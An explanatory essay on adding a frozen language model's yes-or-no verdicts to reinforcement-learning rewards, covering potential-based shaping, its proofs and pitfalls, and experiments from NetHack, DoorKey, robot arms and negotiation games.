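# Using a frozen language model's yes-or-no judgements to shape rewards for reinforcement-learning agents

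## What a language model's yes or no adds to an agent's reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The environment is whatever the agent acts on, such as a video game or a simulated robot arm. At each step, the agent observes the environment's current state and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and gives a reward, which is often zero. A policy is the agent's rule for picking actions, which maps each state to an action or to a probability for each available action. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, such as one game of chess.

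Training adjusts the policy to increase the return, which is the sum of the rewards in an episode, with later rewards counting for less. If the rewards at successive steps are r₀, r₁, r₂, …, the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on the tenth step adds 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, to the return.

The environment reward is the reward that comes from the task itself. In many tasks it is sparse, meaning that it is zero almost everywhere, with a single reward on completion. Designers like sparse rewards because +1 for solving the task and 0 for anything else is easy to write and matches the goal exactly. However, Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024) point out in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* that such rewards are very hard to learn from.

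Suppose, for example, that an agent has to pass through ten rooms, each with two doors. One door leads onwards and the other ends the episode, and the only reward is 1 for leaving the tenth room by the right door. An untrained agent that picks doors at random succeeds with probability (1/2)¹⁰, so it needs 1,024 episodes on average to get its first reward. With twenty rooms, it needs over a million. It learns nothing from the failures, because an attempt that got nine doors right and one that went wrong at the first door both have a return of 0. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) analyses a grid version of this puzzle, which has since become a standard test of how well agents explore.

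If an observer says "yes" after every right door and "no" after every wrong one, the agent can avoid any door that got a "no". Each room then adds half a failed episode on average, so the agent should succeed on about its sixth attempt.

A language model can stand in for that observer. A frozen judge is a language model (or a vision-language model, which also takes images) whose weights stay fixed while its answers help to reward the agent. It does not act in the environment itself. Its answer about a state, an action or a whole episode is called the verdict. *The RL/LLM Taxonomy Tree* (Pternea, Singh and colleagues, 2024) reviews 24 studies that combine language models with reinforcement learning, and it classifies this use under language models that help train another agent. In the better-known arrangement, reinforcement learning improves the language model.

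### From a state to a bonus

A text-only judge can't read the state directly, so the conversion begins with a caption that describes the state in words. Some environments supply one. NetHack, a dungeon game, prints messages as the player moves, such as a line announcing that a goblin has died. In other environments, a program or another model has to write the caption. In *LLM-Driven Intrinsic Motivation for Sparse Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Quadros, Silva and Alves, 2025), code turns the agent's view into a list of visible objects in DoorKey, a small grid world where the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a green square. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) treats the captioner as a function from states to strings and assumes that it is concise and deterministic, so the same state always yields the same text. Whatever the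 caption leaves out cannot affect the verdict. If a list of visible objects omits the key in the agent's hand, the judge cannot credit the agent for picking it up.

The caption then goes into a prompt with a task description and a question. Quadros and his co-authors tell the model the agent's mission and which objects it sees, then ask it to rate from 0 to 10 how much the new state helps with the mission. Zheng and colleagues use a longer prompt for NetHack. They ask the model to recall what it knows about the game, name the kinds of behaviour to prefer, give four labelled examples and require one of two labels as the answer, FOO for extremely helpful messages and BAR for everything else.

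Next, a program turns the reply into a number, y. The simplest method is to set y to 1 if the reply contains "yes" (or FOO) and to 0 otherwise. This works with any model that returns text, but it discards how strongly the model favoured one answer over the other. A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or fragment of a word) that could come next, and a program with access to these probabilities can compare those for "Yes" and "No". The ratio P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)) gives a score between 0 and 1, which a threshold can convert to a binary verdict. For example, if the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.3, with the rest spread over other tokens, the ratio is about 0.67. That counts as favourable with a threshold of 0.5 but unfavourable with a threshold of 0.8.

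The threshold can matter a good deal. In *VLAW* (2026), a robot-learning system, direct yes-or-no answers were too optimistic and produced a fair number of false positives (favourable verdicts on failed attempts). Requiring a probability above 0.8 for "yes" reduced these substantially. The judge had been fine-tuned for 200 steps, so it was not frozen, but the method does not depend on fine-tuning. Some real successes will also fall below a stricter threshold.

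In *TOPReward*, Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026) use a true-or-false question only to get a graded score. They show a frozen model a video of a robot, add the statement that the video completes a given task, and use the logarithm of the probability of "True" as the reward. They compared this with an earlier method in which the model is given shuffled frames and writes a progress figure for each. With the open model Qwen3-VL-8B, the rank correlation between the scores and the true order of the frames was 0.94 for the probability of "True" and 0.32 for the written figures, over 497 successful episodes. However, the two methods differ in more than the form of the answer, and on a separate collection of robot data the proprietary Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with written figures (0.57 against 0.43). Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to the chat format that Gemini's interface imposes.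 The advantage looks real for open models, but it depends on access to the raw probabilities and control over the prompt.

The last step is addition. The program multiplies y by a constant β, the bonus scale, and adds the product to the environment reward r:

r' = r + βy

The term βy is the shaping bonus. The agent trains on r' with the same learning algorithm it would have used with r, and researchers normally still measure its success on the original task. In DoorKey, a yes for the state in which the agent first sees the key would add β at a point where the environment gives no reward.

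The DoorKey experiment is a weak test of whether the language model's score helps. Quadros and his co-authors combined the score with a novelty bonus, which rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar states. An agent with neither bonus failed to learn. But they ran the novelty bonus alone only three times and the combination only three times. In one run of each group the agent learned almost nothing, and the best of the six runs used the novelty bonus alone.

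### Zero or minus one

The verdict also needs a numerical code, y, and the two usual codes give different rewards for neutral states, which neither advance nor harm the task. For example, an accurate judge answers "no" when asked whether one more step along an empty corridor is progress. That "no" adds nothing to the reward if y is in {0, 1}, but subtracts β if y is in {−1, +1}.

If y is 0 or 1, then 2y − 1 is −1 or +1, so the second coding gives r' = r + 2βy − β. This is the first coding with its bonus doubled and a constant β subtracted at every step. When all episodes have the same length, the subtraction lowers every policy's return equally and doesn't change which policy is best. When episodes can end early, it penalizes longer ones. At β = 0.1, thirty neutral steps (y = 0) lower the return by 3 before discounting, which a goal reward of 1 does not offset, so an agent that can end the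 episode at once, for instance by dying, gets a higher return by doing so.

The wording of the question can cause the opposite problem. If the prompt asks whether the agent is doing all right, the model answers "yes" for neutral states, and the agent earns a bonus for standing still under either coding. Zheng and colleagues avoid both problems by telling the model to classify neutral and lukewarm messages as BAR, which is worth 0.

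### What it means to freeze the judge

Using a frozen model as the judge saves labour. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues that it avoids the need to engineer a reward function by hand or collect expensive data to train one. Nobody has to label the agent's behaviour either. A new task needs a new prompt, and may need little else if the captions already contain the relevant information.

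The drawback is that training does not correct the frozen model's errors. If the model wrongly answers yes for a state, it will generally do so again each time the agent returns there, and training makes the agent return more often to states that give higher reward. A person watching would probably notice the mistake after a while. The formula shows how these errors affect the reward, since r' contains y whether or not y is right. Later evidence bears on how much damage they do in practice.

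Calls to the judge are also slow. In the NetHack system, the game ran at roughly 30,000 steps a second, while a language model on its own graphics processor took 19 to 20 hours to label about 810,000 captions, or around a dozen a second. Storing the answers helps when states recur. Quadros and his co-authors save every prompt with its reply and query the model only for new prompts. But a caption that differs from a stored one by a single word still needs a new query. To avoid these queries, researchers train a distilled reward model, a small network that learns to predict the frozen judge's verdicts and then supplies y at every step in the judge's place. It is fast enough to keep up with the environment and can answer for captions the judge never saw, but it reproduces the judge's errors and adds some of its own.

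### Human trainers came first

Researchers used human feedback in this way before large language models existed. In *TAMER*, Knox and Stone (2008) had human trainers send reward signals to an agent as it played Tetris, and the agent learned to clear more than 50 lines on average by its third game. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) note that a spoken "yes" or "no" would work as well as a button, since a program can convert either to a number. Their agent fits a model of the trainer's feedback and picks the action for which that model predicts the most approval. It skips the update when the trainer is silent, because silence may only mean that the trainer has stopped paying attention. It also ignores the environment reward, so that the trainer has full control. In *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*,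 Knox and Stone (2010) tested eight ways to combine the two signals on a task in which a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. One method adds the predicted human feedback, times a weight, to the environment reward, which is r + βy with y based on a person's judgement. It was the only method that consistently beat reinforcement learning alone in final performance, doing so under both of the starting conditions they tried. They combined the signals because human feedback is rich in information but flawed, while the environment reward is flawless but carries little information, and the same reasoning applies to feedback from language models.

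*FRESH* (Xiao, Clark and colleagues, 2020) used binary labels in Atari games, where the state is a stack of screen images. An operator watched recorded play and marked actions and states as good, bad or "not sure". A group of small networks learned to predict the labels. When the networks agreed closely enough, the program added 0.2 to the reward for an action they approved of and 0.1 for a state. In Bowling the agent averaged 187 points, 21.4% above a human expert and far above the 70.5 of a standard algorithm without the labels. In Skiing it matched the expert. An earlier system that used human feedback and no game score had already reached about 180 in Bowling, so most of the gain in that game probably came from the human signal. If a language model replaced the operator, the networks would be a distilled reward model in the sense above.

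### What designers vary

Systems built on this formula differ in how they word the prompt, and most of all in what they ask the model to judge. Xiao and colleagues found that in Bowling, labels on actions alone worked nearly as well as labels on both actions and states, while labels on states alone could not guide the agent to a high score. This result comes from one game with human labels, but it is a reason for some caution about judges that see only a caption of the current state. Chen and colleagues found that format also matters, since wrapping the same question in a chat template could substantially reduce the quality of the scores.

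Methods also differ in whether the verdict is binary or graded. A binary verdict is easy to elicit and to check by hand, but it gives the same reward for a few gold pieces as for a rare treasure, a limitation that Zheng and colleagues acknowledge in their own binary labels. Chen and colleagues consider plain success-or-failure answers too coarse to guide an agent through the middle of a task. A graded score can give more guidance if the difference between a 6 and a 7 is more than noise.

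The bonus scale β also matters. If reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and an episode lasts 100 steps, β = 0.01 with a "yes" at every step adds up to as much as the goal reward, before discounting. A much smaller β barely helps the agent, and a much larger one lets the verdicts outweigh the task reward. One option is to reduce the bonus during training. Knox and Stone multiplied their weight by 0.98 after each episode, which leaves about 13% of it after a hundred. The robot system in *LaGEA* (2025) applies its bonus only while the agent is failing and shrinks it as the success rate rises, because a dense signal from a model can overpower a sparse task reward. Xiao and colleagues, however, kept their weights constant and found that this worked well. Another option is potential-based shaping, which rewards the agent for the discounted change in a score from one state to the next instead of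 for the score itself.

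## When a bonus changes which behaviour is best

Adding βy to the environment reward changes the return of every policy, so it can also change which policy has the highest return. An agent may then learn something other than the task even if every verdict is correct.

### The threshold for never finishing

Suppose the agent is in a state that the judge approves of, such as standing at the locked door with the key in hand. It can stay there and collect β at every step, or it can finish the task, which pays R once and ends the episode. Staying forever has a return of

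β + γβ + γ²β + … = β / (1 − γ)

and finishing at once has a return of R. Staying is therefore better whenever β > (1 − γ)R.

With R = 1 and γ = 0.95, the threshold for β is 0.05. At β = 0.04, staying is worth 0.8, so the agent does better to finish. At β = 0.1, staying is worth 2, twice the reward for the task. With γ = 0.99, the threshold falls to 0.01, and the previously harmless bonus of 0.04 makes staying worth 4. Designers often raise γ for long tasks so that a distant reward still counts, which makes the problem worse.

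Staying for n steps and then finishing gives a return of (1 − γⁿ) × β/(1 − γ) + γⁿR, a weighted average of the two returns above. Above the threshold, each extra step of waiting raises the return. If the episode also has a time limit and β is less than R, the best plan is to wait until the last possible step and finish there.

The threshold is lower if the goal is far away. If the goal reward comes after 20 more steps without any bonus, its discounted value is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, so staying is better at any β above about 0.018.

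*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which studies rewards written by language models, warns that bonuses given at every step can favour longer episodes. Giving each bonus only once per episode means the agent gains nothing by waiting, but the paper notes that this can still change which route is best. For example, suppose the goal is 10 steps away directly and 16 steps away by a route that passes a key the task doesn't need. With γ = 0.95, the detour lowers the discounted goal reward from 0.60 to 0.44. A single bonus of 0.2 for the key, discounted by three steps to 0.17, raises the detour's total to 0.61 and makes it the better route. The NetHack system of Zheng and colleagues still gives a bonus for messages that recur, but a smaller one.

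A bonus for entering an approved state has a similar flaw, since the agent can leave and come back to collect it again. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm reported that an agent learning to ride a bicycle towards a goal rode in a loop instead, collecting an extra reward that had seemed reasonable.

### Paying for changes in the verdict

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known failures of this kind to the form of the bonus. Their remedy is potential-based shaping. Every state s has a score Φ(s), called its potential, and the bonus for a step is

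F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

Here s is the state before the action and s' is the state after it. The theorem is that, for any bounded function Φ that is zero at terminal states (those that end an episode), exactly the same policies are optimal under r + F as under r.

The proof adds up the shaping terms over an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, discounting each in the usual way:

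[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The term γᵀΦ(s_T) is zero because the last state has zero potential. In an episode that never ends, it shrinks to zero because Φ is bounded and γ is below 1. That leaves −Φ(s₀). The agent can't influence where it starts, so the shaping lowers every policy's return from that state by the same amount and their ranking stays the same. Starting the sum from any later state s shows that the value of every action in s falls by the same amount, Φ(s).

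*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that, without further assumptions about the environment, a bonus of any other form may make a worse policy optimal. A designer who uses a plain bonus therefore needs another reason to believe it is safe in that environment.

For a binary verdict y, either 0 or 1, let Φ = βy. The table compares this with a plain bonus for the state the agent reaches.

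| Step | Plain bonus | Potential-based bonus | The same with β = 0.1, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering an approved state | β | γβ | +0.095 |
| Staying in approved states | β | −(1 − γ)β | −0.005 |
| Leaving for an unapproved state | 0 | −β | −0.1 |
| Moving between unapproved states | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the agent enters, stays for n steps and leaves, the discounted sum is

γβ − (γ + γ² + … + γⁿ)(1 − γ)β − γⁿ⁺¹β

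The middle part equals (γ − γⁿ⁺¹)β, so the total is zero for every n. The total is also zero for a visit that never ends, because the small penalties for staying add up to γβ. The agent gains nothing by waiting or by going in and out, however large β is.

The verdicts still guide the agent. In the ten-room puzzle from the previous section, suppose the judge approves of every room reached through a right door. In the first room, the agent gets a reward of 0.095 for the right door and 0 for the wrong one. In the later rooms before the last, it gets −0.005 for the right door and −0.1 for the wrong one, because the wrong door ends the episode and the potential drops to zero. The right door's reward is 0.095 higher in every room before the last, so the agent can tell from a single step which door was right.

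Coding a "no" as 0 rather than −1 also no longer changes which policy is best, because the theorem holds for both values and for graded scores.

### What the guarantee requires

The program has to set the potential Φ to 0 in every terminal state, overriding the judge, which will usually answer "yes" when the agent has reached the goal. Otherwise the term γᵀΦ(s_T) stays in the return, and its value depends on how and when the episode ends. For instance, if the judge wrongly answers "yes" about a state in which the agent has died, the agent gets a bonus for dying that is never cancelled.

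With the override in place, finishing from an approved state gives a reward of R − β on the last step. If β is larger than R, this reward is negative. The best policy is still the same, but an agent early in training may learn to avoid the goal. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) keeps the potential below 0.9 for a goal reward of 1, so that the reward for reaching the goal is always positive.

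**The same discount factor.** The γ in F has to be the γ in the agent's return. Some systems leave it out and pay Φ(s') − Φ(s). This equals

[γΦ(s') − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s')

which is the potential-based term plus a plain bonus of (1 − γ)Φ(s'). For a binary verdict, the plain part is (1 − γ)β per step, so the threshold for never finishing is β = R instead of β = (1 − γ)R. At γ = 0.95 that allows a bonus 20 times larger before staying is better than finishing, but it is no longer a guarantee for every β.

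**A verdict that depends only on the state.** Each state's potential enters the sum twice, as γΦ(s') when the agent arrives and as −Φ(s) on the next step. The two values of Φ match if the program stores answers by caption and the same state always gets the same caption. They may differ if the program asks the judge afresh each time, because language models often pick their words partly at random. An agent that gets a "yes" on arrival and a "no" on the next step gains γβ that is never subtracted, while one that gets the opposite order loses γβ.

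Random disagreement of this sort does limited harm. If the chance of a "yes" depends only on the state, then the average verdict is a function of the state, and the average shaping term has the required form. The added noise in the reward slows learning but doesn't change the best policy. Systematic drift is more serious because the differences it causes may not average out. For example, a distilled reward model retrained during the run may give a state one score on arrival and a higher score on the next step.

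Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, dealt with potentials that change over time by adding the time of arrival to the formula:

F = γΦ(s', t') − Φ(s, t)

Here t is the time when the agent arrived in s, and t' is the time when it arrived in s'. The program stores the potential it used on arrival and subtracts that same value on the next step, without querying the judge again. The terms then cancel as before and leave −Φ(s₀, t₀), so the potential can keep changing without changing the best policy.

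One experiment used a maze whose shortest path takes 41 steps. The agent lost 1 point per step and gained 100 at the goal. In one condition, every state got a new random potential between 0 and 50 each time the agent entered it. In another, the random potentials tended to be higher in states further from the goal. Across 100 runs of 1,000 episodes each, agents in both conditions learned the 41-step path, though they took longer than agents without shaping.

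*Length Value Model* (2026) nevertheless recommends a fixed potential, because the standard guarantee does not directly apply when the potential changes during training. This is consistent with Devlin and Kudenko's proof, which covers changing potentials only if the program uses each stored value twice. Müller and Kudenko's agent learns from a store of past steps. Whenever they retrain the potential, they instead recompute the shaping terms for the whole store, so that all the stored rewards come from the same potential at any one time.

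### Why learning can still be slow

The theorem compares policies by their returns but gives no limit on how many episodes an agent needs to find the best one. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* explains how the potential affects learning in the many algorithms that estimate the return following each action in each state. It proves that an agent with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped agent that starts with the potentials as its estimates. The potential is therefore a first guess at how good each state is. Experience gradually replaces this guess, which takes longer if the guess is bad. Devlin and Kudenko showed that the equivalence holds only for fixed potentials.

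The ideal potential for each state is the best return achievable from it. With that potential, the best action has an average shaped reward of zero and every worse action has a negative average, so the agent only needs to look one step ahead. If the language model answers yes for dead ends, the agent will explore those first.

Müller and Kudenko measured how much the accuracy of a model's choices matters when training a simulated robot arm. In their method, a small frozen vision-language model sees pairs of images and picks the one closer to the goal, and a network learns a potential from these choices. To control the error rate, they replaced the model with a program that chose correctly a fixed share of the time, and they ran each setting 20 times on a door-opening task. Choices that were right at least 60% of the time sped up learning. With accuracy below 50%, the agents did worse at first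 than agents with only the sparse reward. But even when every choice was wrong, they eventually learned the task and ended up ahead of the agents without shaping. Müller and Kudenko suggest that the shaping made the agents explore more. That may well be true of this one task, but it is no reason to expect wrong choices to help elsewhere.

Another experiment compared the potential-based form with adding the learned score directly to the sparse reward, using the real model's choices and five runs per method. Both forms helped about equally with opening a window and a microwave. For pressing a button, turning on a burner and flipping a light switch, direct addition interfered with learning, while the potential-based form improved on the sparse reward alone. On two other tasks, the model's choices were no better than chance. Compared with the sparse reward alone, the potential-based form still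 did slightly better on these tasks, and direct addition did worse. The theorem would lead us to expect this pattern, although five runs is a small number.

Potential-based shaping can also help when the bonus does not come from a language model. In *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) converted exploration bonuses into potential-based form, which stopped the agent from settling on a suboptimal policy in DoorKey and a cliff-walking task. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, the potential-based form sped up a humanoid robot's learning only marginally, but the results depended less on the size of the bonus, which is useful when the right β is unknown.

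### A proposition about subgoals

Hounwanou and colleagues apply the theorem to an agent that follows a plan. A language model writes a list of subgoals, such as picking up a key and then unlocking a door. It also scores, from 0 to 1, how close the agent is to completing the current subgoal g. The potential Φ(s, g) is this score times a constant c, which corresponds to β, and the shaping term is

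F = γΦ(s', g) − Φ(s, g)

According to their proposition, for any bounded Φ, every policy that is optimal with this term is also optimal for the original task. The proposition covers any rule for switching subgoals that depends only on the state and the current subgoal. They conclude that wrong scores can slow learning but cannot change which policy is best.

The argument works as long as the subgoal stays the same. But F contains the old subgoal g at both ends of the step. Suppose that the agent arrives in s' at time t and thereby completes g, so the program moves on to the next subgoal, g'. The step into s' pays γΦ(s', g), and the step out of s' subtracts Φ(s', g'). These do not cancel, and the return keeps an extra

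γᵗ[Φ(s', g) − Φ(s', g')]

An accurate score is near 1 for the subgoal just completed and near 0 for the next one, so the agent gains about c, before discounting, for each subgoal it completes. This is a plain bonus, and it can change which policy is best.

Suppose an agent can finish at once for a reward of 1, or first spend a step fetching a key it doesn't need. With γ = 0.95, finishing at once returns 1 and fetching the key first returns 0.95. If the plan's first subgoal is to fetch the key, with a score of 0 before the agent has it and 1 afterwards, and the next subgoal's score starts at 0, then fetching the key first returns 0.95c + 0.95, while finishing at once still returns 1. Fetching the key is then better for any c above about 0.053, so the proposition is false as stated. Needless subgoals are also common in practice. When Hounwanou and colleagues tested their planner on 20 small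 grid-world tasks, its plans had eight subgoals on average, about five of which matched nothing in the hand-written solutions.

The fix is to score the new state against the new subgoal, so that F = γΦ(s', g') − Φ(s, g). Ng and colleagues' theorem then applies, with each state-subgoal pair counting as one state. However, the score falls from about 1 to about 0 when the agent completes a subgoal, so the agent receives a negative reward. Adding the number of completed subgoals to the score before multiplying by c would remove this drop.

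Hounwanou and colleagues checked their proposition on a three-state problem, but did not test a change of subgoal. One action takes the agent from s₀ to s₁ and then to the terminal state s₂, with a reward of 1 for the last move. The other action gives a reward of −0.1 and sends the agent back to s₀. With γ = 0.9, going straight from s₀ to s₂ gives a discounted return of 0.9. They compared all four fixed policies under four potentials: zero everywhere, 1 everywhere, one with reversed signs, and an adversarial one with values up to 20 times the reward. Going straight to s₂ was the best policy under all four.

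However, the check leaves a nonzero potential at the terminal state, s₂. With a potential of 1 everywhere, the reported return is 0.71. If s₂ had zero potential, the return would be 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. The difference is the final term, 0.9² × 1 = 0.81. The paper describes this term as vanishing, which is correct for an episode that never ends, but this one ends after two steps.

A positive potential at s₂ cannot change the best policy here, because it only adds to the reward for finishing, but a negative one can make it best never to finish. If Φ is 0 at s₀ and s₁ and −2 at s₂, going straight to the end returns 0.9 − 1.62 = −0.72, while moving back and forth between s₀ and s₁ forever returns about −0.47. The framework's scores are never negative, but the proposition covers any bounded potential. With positive scores, the same omission can matter in tasks with more than one kind of ending, such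 as success or death.

The paper's only training experiment, on DoorKey, does not test the shaping term, because Hounwanou and colleagues set c to 0 to avoid calling the model at every step, which would have taken weeks on their hardware. The agent with a plan succeeded in 9.3% of episodes and an ordinary agent in 28.1%, over three runs each, with wide and overlapping uncertainty ranges. Both trained for 30,000 steps on a task that typically needs about 500,000. The agent with a plan never advanced beyond its first subgoal, because the program recognized completed subgoals by keywords and the model had phrased its subgoals differently.

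### Potentials from error-prone rankings

Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Noisy Feedback*, designed a reward for judges that often make mistakes. They describe two consecutive states in words and ask the model whether the transition from one to the other is good. A network then learns a score σ(s) for each state. It treats the probability of a "yes" as

1 / (1 + e^−(σ(s') − σ(s)))

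and training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the answers. The agent's reward for a step is the difference σ(s') − σ(s).

The method can ask the model the same question several times. If a share p of the answers is "yes", the best fit for that pair of states taken alone is σ(s') − σ(s) = ln(p / (1 − p)). The difference is about 2.2 with 90% "yes", about 0.4 with 60%, and zero when the answers are evenly split. Lin and colleagues prove that the evenly split case gives zero in general, so the agent gets no bonus for such a step.

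They call the score a potential, but their reward does not meet the conditions of Ng and colleagues' theorem. The formula has no γ, and the score differences replace the environment reward instead of adding to it. If they had used the exact potential-based form with no environment reward, every policy from a given start would have had the same return, leaving the agent nothing to learn. They found that in most of the environments the agent exploited the reward unless they subtracted a constant penalty at each step. Müller and Kudenko point out that the method can therefore learn suboptimal policies.

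Lin and colleagues tested four language models on grid worlds with zero, one and two locked doors. They measured accuracy on 1,000 pairs of states from each world. The second figure in each table cell is the accuracy of the network trained on the model's answers.

| Model | No locked door | One locked door | Two locked doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 69% / 77% | 54% / 55% | 58% / 66% |
| Mixtral | 76% / 89% | 65% / 74% | 60% / 66% |
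| Llama-3 70B | 93% / 98% | 89% / 97% | 90% / 96% |
| GPT-4 | 100% / 100% | 98% / 98% | 99% / 99% |

The network was at least as accurate as the model whose judgements it was trained on, and often more accurate, although a distilled reward model usually adds errors of its own. The network has to fit one score per state to thousands of comparisons, so isolated errors tend to average out.

With one question per pair and either GPT-4 or Llama-3 70B as the judge, score differences led to faster learning and higher final rewards than using σ(s) itself as the reward. With Mixtral or Llama-3 8B, the agent didn't learn to solve the worlds with locked doors under either method. Learning with score differences was also less sensitive to the size of the step penalty. In the world with one locked door, many penalty sizes stopped the agent from learning when σ(s) was the reward.

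Lin and colleagues tested how much repeating questions helps by adding random errors to correct rankings for the world with two locked doors. They simulated one to ten answers per pair, at accuracies from 60% to 90%, and ran each setting three times. At 60% accuracy, the agent's return was about zero with one answer per pair and close to the best possible with ten.

The result depends on the errors being independent. If each of ten answers has a separate 60% chance of being right, the majority is right 63% of the time, wrong 17% of the time and tied otherwise. But a frozen judge that misreads a caption may give the same wrong answer all ten times, and the network will then learn a large difference in the wrong direction. Lin and colleagues' proof covers only inconsistent answers. In their tests on two grid worlds and two simulated control tasks, querying Mixtral five times per pair gave faster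 learning and higher rewards than querying it once in all four environments, which suggests that at least some of its errors are inconsistent.

Lin and colleagues' experiment with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, probably shows the other kind of error. The robot should move forward without falling, so the prompt asked the models to compare its speed in consecutive states. The weaker models favoured moving faster over simply moving forward, and with these models, using score differences worked less well than using σ(s) directly. The researchers blame the difficulty of writing a suitable prompt. More answers to the same prompt would not necessarily have helped.

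## Negotiation games and a robot arm: the verdict as the whole reward and as an addition

Training an agent on a frozen language model's verdicts goes back to two studies from 2023. Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Design with Language Models*, used the verdict as the agent's entire reward. Later that year, Chu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning of Robotic Manipulations via Feedback from Large Language Models*, added verdicts to a robot's environment reward.

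Both judges are long superseded, so their accuracy is a poor guide to what a current model would achieve. Chu and colleagues used Vicuna-13B, a small open model that anyone can still download. Kwon and colleagues used text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that ran only on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists the model's shutdown date as 4 January 2024, so nobody outside the company can repeat the experiments with the same judge.

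### A prompt in four parts

Kwon and colleagues wanted to help users whose goals are hard to write as a formula. For example, it isn't obvious what equation would reward an agent for negotiating in a versatile way, but a user who wants such an agent could easily pick out a few negotiations that were versatile and a few that weren't.

The prompt joins four pieces of text:

1. a description of the task, such as that Alice and Bob are negotiating how to split some books, hats and balls;
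2. the user's objective, given as labelled examples or as a description;
3. an account of the episode that the agent has just finished;
4. a question, such as whether Alice is a versatile negotiator.

The user writes the second part once, before training. After each episode, a program fills in the third part and sends the prompt to the model. A parser then searches the reply for "Yes" or "No" and returns 1 for "Yes" or 0 for "No". In the rare cases where it finds neither, the program skips the episode, because a reward of 0 would train the agent as if it had failed.

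In the earlier notation, the reward is r' = y. The environment reward r is not used in training, even where the game has its own points. The agent gets one verdict per episode, so it can't collect more by waiting in an approved state. But the reward is as sparse as before, since a negotiation of up to 100 steps still produces a single number. No other reward offsets a wrong verdict. The best policy is whichever one gets the most "yes" answers, and potential-based shaping can't help because there is no task reward to preserve.

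### Results in three games

Kwon and colleagues scored the judge against programs they wrote to compute the correct verdict for each objective. Label accuracy is the share of the judge's verdicts that match the program's, and agent accuracy is how often the trained agent's behaviour meets the objective. They trained three agents per setting.

| Game | Labels: baseline | Labels: GPT-3 | Agent: baseline | Agent: GPT-3 | Agent: correct verdicts |
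|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum Game | 67% | 91% | 67% | 90% | 100% |
| Matrix games | 19% | 61% | 54% | 88% | 100% |
| DealOrNoDeal | 50% | 90% | 33% | 80% | 84% |

In the first and third rows, the baseline is a small network trained on the same examples that were in GPT-3's prompt. In the matrix games, the baseline is GPT-3 without the objective in its prompt.

In the **Ultimatum Game**, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. The agent was the second player and had to learn which offers a user considered unacceptable: less than 30% of the sum, less than 60%, less than $10, less than $100, or anything other than an equal split.

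With ten labelled examples, GPT-3 and the network were about equally accurate. With one example, GPT-3 was more accurate than the network, but its prompt also included an explanation of the example. In the example that Kwon and colleagues print, the second player rejects an offer of $0.22 out of $10, and the explanation is that the player should reject it because it is less than $3. This reveals the user's threshold, 30% of the $10, which the network could only infer from a single offer. When Kwon and colleagues removed the explanation, GPT-3's label accuracy fell by about 32 percentage points and agent accuracy by 29.

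The experiment therefore shows that a language model can apply a rule stated in words, which is useful when the user can state the rule. It is weaker evidence that the model can infer a preference from examples.

**Matrix games** are two-player games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player picks one of two actions and a table gives the rewards for the four possible outcomes. The prompt listed the outcomes and asked which of them met a known standard, without giving examples. The standards were the greatest total reward, equal rewards, Rawlsian fairness (the worse-off player gets as much as possible) and Pareto-optimality (neither player could get more without the other getting less).

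In Chicken, for instance, the rewards were (2, 2), (1, 3), (3, 1) and (0, 0). The first three outcomes are Pareto-optimal, but only the first meets the Rawlsian standard. A reply that included any wrong outcome scored zero for label accuracy.

The agents were right more often than the labels because an agent needs to find only one correct outcome. If the judge labels only (2, 2) as Pareto-optimal, it makes two false negatives, but the agent still learns a correct answer. All the agents trained on GPT-3's answers met the standards for total reward and equality, and 75% met each of the other two standards.

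Without the objective in the prompt, GPT-3's label accuracy was close to that of random guessing, which averages 12.5% over the four standards. Agents trained on these labels still met the standard 54% of the time, because several of the four outcomes often qualify. That 54% is the baseline for the 88% achieved with the full prompt.

Some of GPT-3's accuracy probably came from the games being in its training data. When Kwon and colleagues shuffled which actions led to which rewards, accuracy fell for most standards, and the advantage over the baseline shrank from 48 points to 36. They also chose the prompt's wording using one of the four test games, and read the replies by hand because the format varied too much for a parser.

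In **DealOrNoDeal**, an agent called Alice bargains with a fixed partner, Bob, over books, hats and balls that each values differently. She first learned to negotiate from records of human bargaining, then learned one of four styles through reinforcement learning. A versatile Alice never makes the same proposal twice, and a stubborn one keeps repeating a proposal. A competitive Alice ends with more points than Bob, and a push-over ends with fewer. The prompt contained three labelled negotiations with short explanations.

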